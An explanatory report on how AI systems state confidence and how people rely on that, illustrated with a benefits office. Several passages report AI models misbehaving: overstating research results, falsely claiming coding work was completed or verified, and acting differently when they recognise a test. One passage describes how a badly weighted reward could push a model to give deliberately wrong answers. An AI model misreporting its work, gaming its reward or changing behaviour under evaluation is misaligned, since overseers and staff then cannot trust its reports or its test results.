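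Abstention depends on good discrimination. If model A in the earlier example withheld all answers below 75% confidence, it would answer nothing, and with a cutoff of 65% it would answer everything. Model B could withhold its 400 doubtful answers and leave only 30 errors among the remaining 600, though 130 of the withheld answers would have been right.

### Why training rewards guessing

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues trace many hallucinations to facts that appear only once in the training text. A model can learn spelling and grammar from recurring patterns, and the names of capital cities from repetition, but no pattern predicts an obscure person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains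 no errors. Their 2026 paper mentions town meeting notes as another source of one-off facts. Much of the information residents ask a council for, such as the rules of a local hardship fund, may also appear only once.

Gaps in a model's knowledge would do less harm if its answers disclosed them. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers choose and adjust them by their scores on tests, most of which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

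They propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *c* therefore expects:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining scores zero. A model with confidence *c* should then answer if *c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which simplifies to *c* > *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) The expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.6 at 60%. With this penalty, OpenAI's o4-mini would have scored −201 points for every 100 SimpleQA questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56, so both would have done better to decline every question, although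 neither had been told about such a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. They concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot, so a model that behaves well on such a test could still guess too much in an office. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does in each setting, but they consider this impractical for a general test. It is more realistic for an organization with one recurring task. If a wrong answer about an appeal deadline does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

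This explanation puts a lot of blame on the public tests, which make caution less attractive to developers but don't prevent it. Developers can train their models with penalties that the tests lack. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked when they wrote the 2025 paper, released the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy score.

Researchers also reach different conclusions about whether hallucination is inevitable, depending on whether they let a system decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a database of known answers and said "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because the proof requires a model to match the truth on every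 input. For a benefits office, the reply supports a system that answers a limited set of questions and refers the rest to staff.

### Training for calibration

Many developers now improve a model's reasoning by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that this reward ignores confidence, so a model receives the same reward for a confident error as for a hesitant one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which covers small models for tasks such as sending messages to the right department, predicts that this kind of reward, scored as 1 or 0, will produce overconfidence.

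One remedy is to make the model state a confidence with its answer and to reward both. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes such a method, RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025. With the Brier score as the penalty, and "outcome" standing for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between those points and its stated confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence then scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence scores only −0.01. If the model is right 70% of the time, it averages 0.45 by stating 90% and 0.49 by stating 70%. A model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, averages *p*², so it also scores higher by finding answers that are more likely to be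 right.

A reward that weights calibration too heavily can encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately. Suppose a developer doubled the calibration penalty. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 0.12 on average by giving its best answer and honestly stating its confidence. It could avoid the loss by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

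*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that some published rewards are not based on proper scoring rules, so they may not encourage honest confidence. For example, if a reward used the Brier score without the square, a model that is right 70% of the time would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% but only 0.30 by stating 100%, so training would teach it to claim certainty.

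Other methods use different signals of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains on the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as with its final answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses agreement among a model's answers instead of stated confidence. It rewards the model when its correct answers agree with each other and its incorrect answers disagree, which should make agreement a better guide to accuracy.

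All these methods require a way to check the model's answers. Mathematical answers are easy to check, but a benefits office may not learn for months, if ever, whether a decision was right. Its feedback may also be incomplete. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a misrouted message, which shows that the chosen department was wrong but not which one was right. A model that learned calibration from mathematics may not be well calibrated on questions about household composition.

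### How current models perform

In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues also told the four models how errors would affect their scores. With a penalty of 1 point per error, stating the scoring rule in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Leading models in late 2025 were therefore overconfident about obscure facts, even when told the penalty for errors.

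Newer models know more, but they aren't always better at declining questions they can't answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy and on the overall index, but only 15th at avoiding wrong answers. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has the same weakness, because it gives wrong answers to three quarters of the questions it can't answer correctly. Anthropic has since released two updates, the latest announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the ranking may have changed.

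OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. Astra was also less likely to repeat the flagged errors. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use. The test also measures how often the model is wrong, and a model can make fewer errors without getting better at signaling when it might be wrong.

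Another OpenAI test comes closer to measuring stated uncertainty. Researchers gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Sol also gave misleading reports of its work four times as often in coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty, such as claiming to have completed or verified something it had not. OpenAI ran both tests without its standard instructions against such behavior, so the rates may be lower in its own products.

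Models can overstate the results of long projects as well as short tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. This evidence covers only two models and one task, but the same problem could arise if an office without analysts asked an AI agent to test its fraud software and write a report. If the agent exaggerated the results, nobody in the office would have the expertise to notice.

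Even experts catch exaggerations most easily when they already know the right result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. In open-ended work, it is often unclear what would count as a correct result, and then nobody can measure how well calibrated the model's claims are.

### When a vendor's calibration doesn't carry over

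Even an accurate calibration figure from a vendor may be wrong for a particular buyer, because calibration is an average over the cases in the test. Suppose a vendor collects 1,000 answers that its model gave with 90% confidence. The model is right on 95% of the 800 answers about simple claims and 70% of the 200 about self-employed people. That makes 760 + 140 = 900 right answers, so the model is perfectly calibrated at this level. In a seaside town with many small businesses, 300 of the 1,000 answers might concern simple claims and 700 self-employed people. At the same accuracy rates, the model would get 285 + 490 = 775 right, which makes it overconfident by 12.5 percentage points in that town.

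The town's staff may also phrase questions differently from the vendor's testers or leave out facts that the testers included, and a model's confidence can't reflect a fact that only the caseworker knows. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about cellphones. The answer may be right for the question as written but wrong for the person who asked it.

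Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behavior. The audits covered conduct in general, not just factual answers, so they don't show that test awareness distorts calibration. But they give buyers another reason not to assume that a model will behave in the office as it did in the vendor's tests.

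### Faults outside the model

A model calculates its confidence from the input it receives. If a form puts a family's weekly income into a field for monthly income, the model receives about a quarter of the true figure and may report 99% confidence that the family qualifies for help, even if its reasoning is flawless. Asking ten times would produce ten matching answers, because each would use the same wrong income. OXREC's swapped formulas were this kind of fault in the software around the score, and a confidence figure would not have revealed them.

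Models can report some faults but may miss others. In OpenAI's test with the broken search tool, the model could tell that the search was unavailable. But if the tool works and returns last year's benefit rates, the model may have no sign that anything is wrong. Similarly, a model might question a claimant's age of 212 but accept an age that is ten years too high.

Conformal prediction offers partial protection because it compares outputs with known answers. If an office runs its 99 decided claims through the complete system, with the same forms and data feeds that staff use, an existing fault will tend to make the lists longer. But if a software update introduces the fault a month later, the cutoff won't change, and the office will go on assuming that its lists are right 90% of the time.

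## Experiments on whether stated uncertainty changes reliance

In experiments, telling people how uncertain a system is has often changed their trust in it or their reliance on it without making their decisions more accurate, because doubting an answer doesn't tell them the correct one. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office reads that a system is only 55% sure a claimant lives alone. The caseworker may think less of the system, which is a change in trust, or accept fewer of its wrong answers, which is a change in reliance, and still not make more correct decisions.

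### Confidence scores without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Each participant made 40 predictions, first deciding alone and then choosing between their own answer and a machine-learning model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

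Participants who saw the model's confidence figures switched to its answer more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Participants who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues describe this as better-calibrated trust, though they measured reliance, that is, what participants did.

The figures did not make final decisions significantly more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%. To see why the figures didn't help, suppose that a person is right with probability *h*, the model is right with probability *c*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question:

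probability that the model is right = *c*(1 − *h*) / [*c*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *c*)]

This is above one half whenever *c* is greater than *h*. If participants had been right 65% of the time on every kind of case, they would have done better to ignore the model when its confidence was 55%, because it would have been right in only 40% of disagreements. But the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for participants, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Low confidence correctly indicated that the model's answer was less reliable, but participants would not have done better by using their own.

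The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have been too small to detect a modest gain. Confidence figures have improved accuracy in other experiments. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites one by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged the sentiment of texts and answered questions.

### Hedging in words

Kim and colleagues tested hedges in the answer itself. They gave 404 online participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. One group saw these answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

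| | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 3.95 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 3.66 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 3.80 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | – | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly changed all three outcomes, while impersonal hedges changed none of them significantly. However, the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on these measures, so the results do not show that an AI system should say "I". People were also less interested in using the system again after first-person hedges than after impersonal ones.

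The researchers attached hedges to both right and wrong answers, so a hedge didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by making people more cautious about a system that was no more accurate than a coin toss. People with no AI did best, and they used their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI's answers without hedges.

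Small differences in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm quite sure it's". The reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. Even so, a vendor that changed "pretty" to "quite" in a software update could greatly increase reliance without changing the model's accuracy.

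### When a hedge costs right answers

A hedge can also make people reject an answer that was right. This *overcorrection* gets less attention than overtrust, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that rejecting correct answers can do as much harm as accepting wrong ones. Within the two groups that saw hedges, Kim and colleagues compared the accuracy of people's final answers with and without a hedge:

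| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI's answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the answer was right. The AI was wrong half the time, so the hedges helped overall. But if an office's system hedged 1,000 answers and only 100 were wrong, first-person hedges would, at the same rates, prevent about 8 wrong decisions and cause 27. Impersonal hedges would prevent about 15 and cause 105.

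At these rates, a first-person hedge does more good than harm only if at least 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. For an impersonal hedge, the figure is about 43%. These thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. They may also overstate the harm of first-person hedges, because people who never saw a hedge were right 88.5% of the time when the AI was right, about the same as people who saw a first-person hedge on a right answer.

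A vendor that adds the same cautious phrase to every answer still casts doubt on correct ones, and this problem gets worse as models improve. If a model is 95% accurate, 95% of the phrases are attached to correct answers. To avoid this, the model has to hedge mainly when it is wrong, which current methods do only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its correct ones.

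### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbots explain their answers but give no confidence figure, so readers have to guess how reliable each answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people guess. The 301 online participants estimated how likely answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o were to be right. Each judged 40 answers, on academic subjects or trivia, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

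Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time, but participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59 to 60% of the time (chance would be 50%). The models' explanations therefore failed to convey much of the information about errors contained in their internal confidence.

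A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and whether it expressed low, medium or high confidence. People trusted answers with long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than those with short ones (typically 34), but were no better at spotting wrong answers. A council that asks its vendor for fuller explanations could therefore make its staff more confident without helping them find errors.

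Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They analyzed only the judgments where the two happened to match, and didn't test a system designed to match them. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and a better guide to which answers were right. But on the academic questions, where participants also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate. They had little knowledge of their own to draw on. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

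### Scores for words and steps of reasoning

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps readers to see which parts of a long answer are doubtful, rather than a single score for the whole answer. They gave 192 online participants eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of reasoning, and one saw doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could follow links and search the web.

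None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Accuracy was 65.7% with no uncertainty shown, 61.7% with a single score, 64.6% with scores for each step and 64.8% with shaded words. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a gain of a few points.

Two of the displays changed behavior in ways that should worry an office. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty. Their agreement was higher for both right and wrong answers, possibly because a few red words made the rest of the answer look safe.

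People who saw scores for each step checked less. They opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. But their answers were no more accurate than the other group's, so the experiment found no benefit that offset the reduced checking.

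*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial with a similar result. Its 400 participants solved logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The trial compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some groups, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

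### Whether people notice a misleading figure

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave some participants misleading confidence figures in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, unlike the researchers in the experiments above, whose figures varied in quality but were not meant to mislead. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

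In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten photographs without learning the correct answers. In the second, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on the practice photographs. Everyone then identified 30 more photographs without feedback.

| Average stated confidence | Noticed the problem, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Noticed the problem, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
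|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

Without help, only about a quarter of participants noticed a misleading confidence figure. Participants who used the overconfident AI trusted it no less than others trusted the calibrated one, and they accepted more of its wrong answers. A ten-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy removed about 40% of the benefit of using the AI.

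The warnings and feedback helped most people notice the problem, but accuracy didn't significantly improve. People who knew the AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Here a true warning caused overcorrection too, because people lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, even though the answers were as good as before.

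People were right about 65% of the time on their own, so the calibrated group's gain of 12 points would put it at about 77%, above the AI's 70%. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers, so its mistakes didn't have to fall on the photographs that people found hard, and people had more chance to correct them than in the income experiment. But no group used the AI without confidence figures, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from seeing them.

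### Confidence that rubs off

An AI system's stated confidence can also change how confident people are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 online participants each make 120 income predictions: 40 alone, 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

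Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved toward the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer afterward. Their accuracy did not change. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. At the start, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later stages the correlation was close to zero.

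The AI in this experiment was almost perfectly calibrated, so even accurate confidence figures can distort people's confidence in their own judgment. A caseworker who is right 64% of the time may begin to feel 80% sure after a month with a system that is right 80% of the time. A manager who relies on staff to speak up when they are unsure would then hear fewer doubts, even though the staff's work had not improved.

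Participants' self-confidence drifted less toward the AI's confidence when they received immediate feedback on each prediction. The drift persisted without feedback, but among participants who received it, self-confidence in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Some of the drift could have come from practice, since the study had no comparison group that didn't see the AI's confidence. Li and colleagues also found that participants with worse calibration rejected more of the AI's correct advice, but this is only a correlation.

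Both sets of experiments suggest that misleading confidence is most dangerous where nobody can check the answers. Few people notice it on their own. In the photograph experiment, the warning came from researchers who knew the AI's true accuracy because they had set it. An office that has never tested its system cannot give its staff such a warning. It also cannot give them prompt feedback, so their self-confidence may keep drifting toward whatever figure the vendor's software displays.

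### Deciding first, and other remedies

Researchers have tested other ways to reduce overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most of them into displays of the model's certainty and designs that get people to consider the evidence themselves. The second group includes *cognitive forcing*, which is meant to keep people from quickly accepting the AI's answer, for example by making them decide before they see it. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance but takes more effort.

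The experiments on stated uncertainty provide little evidence about whether it works better for people to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Everyone in the income and photograph experiments decided first, and nobody in the medical ones had to, so none of them isolates the effect of that step. Deciding first isn't enough to prevent overtrust, though, because people who had already identified a photograph still accepted more wrong answers when the AI was overconfident.

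Deciding first is also expensive, because the office loses most of the time it bought the system to save.

Explanations take less staff time, but they seem to do less than confidence figures to help people choose when to rely on a model. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants saw a chart of how each fact had affected the model's prediction. They relied on the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, and their decisions were no more accurate. Only nine people saw the charts, so this is weak evidence on its own. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less overreliance. However, the dermatology study described earlier found that a source that only seems to support a wrong answer can make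 that answer more convincing.

### From individuals to offices

These results only partly carry over to organizations. The participants were mostly online workers, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job, so the experiments don't show how doctors or caseworkers would respond. The models are also far behind current systems, since even the 2026 experiment used GPT-4o-mini. The AI in both medical experiments was wrong half the time, which makes hedging look more useful than it would be with a more accurate model.

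The finding most likely to carry over is that stated uncertainty improves decisions only when people have another way to find the right answer. A caseworker may find it in the claimant's file or by phoning the claimant, and neither requires knowledge of machine learning. So staff can sometimes correct individual answers even when their office can't evaluate the system as a whole. But if they are reviewing something they don't understand, such as a consultant's statistical model, stated uncertainty may only make them uneasy.

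Staff also need time to check hedged answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 2.23 minutes on answers with an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes on answers without one. Checking a benefit claim takes much longer than looking up a medical fact. A caseworker who has time to check 14 claims a day cannot act on 30 hedges. The caseworker may learn to ignore them, as the operators in Parasuraman and Riley's research stopped using alarms that were often false.

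All these experiments randomized individuals. No published study appears to have randomized uncertainty displays across offices or teams, so nobody knows whether such a display reduces overtrust in an organization. Managers might respond by raising quotas, reasoning that staff need to check only the doubtful cases. Colleagues might agree to ignore scores below a certain level, or a supervisor might forbid overrides when the score is high. An experiment on people working alone cannot detect these effects, so a vendor overstates the evidence if it cites one as proof that its confidence display makes a product safe to rely on.

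A trial across offices would need many people, because colleagues influence each other and so provide less independent evidence than strangers do. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of participants by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (people per office − 1) × correlation between colleagues

With 20 offices, 30 caseworkers in each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 2.45, so 600 caseworkers provide about as much information as 245 people working separately. A trial of this size is too large for most councils, but a national benefits agency could run one by introducing the display in randomly chosen offices first and having experienced staff independently decide a sample of claims from every office.

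## Using stated uncertainty and outside testing inside an organization

Until someone runs such a trial, an office that buys a system with a confidence display has to work out how to use it. A low confidence figure helps only if it reaches somebody with the time, evidence and authority to change the decision. It may pass through software, colleagues and reports first, and any of them can leave it out.

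### Where the warning gets lost

Suppose a model in a benefits office classifies a claimant as living alone, but with only 55% confidence, because the tenancy record lists a second adult. The vendor's screen shows just the word "Single", so the caseworker can't tell this claim from one the model classified with 99% confidence.

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that public buyers usually let the vendor decide where uncertain cases go, which decisions a person must confirm and what the system must log. They want the contract to specify these things, and the buyer's own staff to try them out before accepting the product. They warn that a vendor can supply an override button that nobody has time to use. Their proposal draws on earlier literature, and they leave testing it to future work.

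A good screen shows the confidence figure to its first reader, but later readers may not see it. The caseworker passes the file to a colleague, a summarizing tool shortens it, and the supervisor reads only "household of one". If each handover preserves 80% of caveats, only about half remain after three. Storing the confidence figure in its own field of the record would help, because nobody could then drop it by rewriting a sentence.

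Some products attach the same warning to every output, for example that AI can make mistakes. Like the blanket hedges described earlier, such a warning doesn't help staff work out where to look for errors.

Managers may never see the system's uncertainty. A typical monthly report counts claims processed and days taken, so a claim flagged as uncertain shows up only as a delay. A manager who reads only this report has good reason to ask the vendor for fewer flags.

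### What flags can do for weak reviewers

Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims a month with the model's help, and 600 of the model's answers are wrong. The model flags the 1,000 answers it is least sure about, and these contain 360 of the errors. So 36% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 2.7% of the other 9,000. The number of errors left after review depends on which claims the reviewers read and on their detection rate:

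| Claims reviewed | Errors left if reviewers catch 90% | Errors left if reviewers catch 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 546 | 585 |
| The 1,000 flagged claims | 276 | 510 |
| All 10,000 | 60 | 450 |

Flags are useful even to weak reviewers, who catch 90 errors among the flagged claims but only 15 in a random thousand. With flags, they also catch more than strong reviewers without them, who find 54 in a random thousand. But flags direct expertise to the claims that need it without making reviewers more skilled. Weak reviewers would leave 450 errors uncaught even if they read every claim, while strong reviewers leave 276 after reading only the flagged tenth.

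Flags also limit the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose the weak reviewers wrongly overturn 5% of the correct answers they see. In a random thousand, they would fix 15 errors and introduce 47, so the office would be better off without their review. Among the flagged claims, they would fix 90 and introduce 32.

Weak reviewers give the manager a misleading picture of the flags. They find 90 errors in 1,000 flagged claims, so 91% of the flags look like false alarms, when the true figure is 64%. This is another case of the testing trap, and it could lead the office to turn off flagging, the product's most useful feature.

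### Sending doubtful cases to people

The most obvious use of a flag is to send the case to a person. Utah has been trying something like this since January 2026 with a system from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system must escalate complex or conflicting cases to a physician, according to the state's reply to its medical board, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

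Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a physician. Human Progress reports that 69% of physician reviews found the escalation appropriate and 31% found it too cautious. By the reviewers' judgment, then, about 87 of every 1,000 requests were escalated unnecessarily.

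That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a new system. Escalated patients also get a telehealth appointment, where the physician can ask for information the system didn't have. Many offices would have no equivalent. A caseworker who receives a flagged claim with the same file the model had, and no time to phone anyone, is in a much worse position.

The 91% measures agreement with physicians, who also disagree with each other, so it is not an accuracy rate. Human Progress also reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals. If two physicians reviewed every recommended renewal and the 91% counts individual reviews, both rejected the renewal in 3% of cases and they disagreed with each other in about 12%. The sample was also small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic.

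The evidence from radiology is stronger. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2023, software scored the mammograms of about 40,000 women for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the highest-risk scans and one read the rest, while a similar number of women got the usual two readings. Sorting the scans cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found about six cancers per 1,000 women instead of five. The trial shows that a good sorting rule can help specialists a great deal, although this one sorted scans by cancer risk rather than by the software's doubt about its own answer.

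The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses software to turn employers' descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes. The software assigns a code only when its confidence is high enough, and staff assign the rest. The software assigned about 5% of the codes in the 2014 data and more than 80% by 2019. The bureau could expand the software's use because it employed people who could code a sample correctly and use it to compare the software with staff. Results of this quality from benefits offices are hard to find, perhaps because few of them learn later which decisions were right.

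An office also needs a rule for flagged cases that nobody gets to. Reviewing 1,000 flagged claims a month at half an hour each takes 500 hours, which is the work of more than three full-time caseworkers. If the office has only two, and the software accepts the model's answer once a deadline passes, some of the claims with the lowest stated confidence go through unchecked. Michigan's MiDAS did something similar when it treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud.

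### Checking the cases the model is sure about

Routing does not catch the 240 errors among the 9,000 claims the model did not flag. Some of these errors come from faults that a confidence figure can't reflect, such as a weekly income entered in the monthly income field. To find them, the office has to have someone decide a random sample of unflagged claims without seeing the model's answers.

A strong reviewer checking 300 such claims a month would find about eight errors, a rate of 2.7%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be between about 1% and 5%. That is precise enough to distinguish a tolerable system from a bad one, but not to detect a small decline in accuracy. The work takes about 150 hours a month, roughly one full-time post.

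The office needs random checks to measure the system, because if it checks only the claims flagged as uncertain, it can't learn whether the model's confidence in the others is justified. The same 300 checks on flagged claims would find 108 errors, far more than random checks find, and a manager under pressure will notice the difference.

The best reviewers should check the random sample of unflagged claims. If the sample contains eight errors and the reviewer catches only two, the office will estimate that its unflagged claims contain 60 errors instead of 240. An office with only one real expert might do well to assign that person to the sample and leave the flagged claims to everyone else. This leaves more errors uncorrected in the short run, but the office needs an accurate result from the sample to decide whether to keep the system.

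### Reports that managers can act on

A monthly report to managers could include the volume of claims, the error rate in the random sample, and the *abstention rate*, which is the share of cases the model declined or passed to a person. Staff can count abstentions without any expertise. If the rate falls from 10% to 4% in the month after a software update, the vendor may have improved the model, or the update may have made it overconfident. The manager can't determine which from the abstention rate, but the drop is a reason to check the sample.

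Managers can easily overreact to such figures. If the reviewer finds eight errors in 300 claims one month and 13 in 300 the next, the difference could easily be due to chance, even though it is an increase of more than half. Combining three months' figures gives a better guide.

Measures also tend to become less reliable when organizations reward people for improving them. For example, a vendor paid according to the share of claims processed automatically can increase that share by lowering the confidence threshold. Managers should therefore look at that share together with the error rate, and decide beforehand what error rate would make them stop using the system.

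Many public bodies do little to check the AI they use. Government Technology reports that New York State's comptroller, who audits the state's agencies, examined their use of AI from 2019 to late 2024 and found that they had not periodically reviewed its accuracy. This included software that monitored prisoners' phone calls and looked for fraudulent driver's license applications. The software may still have worked well.

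### Warnings about untested cases, and instructions for checking

A system could also warn staff when a case lies outside what the vendor tested. If the vendor tested its software only on claims in English from people under 66, ordinary code can stop a claim that is in Polish or from a pensioner. Relying on the model itself to detect unfamiliar cases is less dependable, since it may give a confident answer about a kind of household that was rare in its training data. But simple limits work only if the vendor discloses what it tested, and the study of FactSheets found that vendors often don't.

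The system could also tell the user how to check the answer. Instead of "55% confident", the screen could read, "Look at the tenancy agreement. If two adults signed it, this answer is probably wrong." A percentage only raises doubt, but this instruction also gives the caseworker a way to find the right answer, and following it requires no knowledge of statistics.

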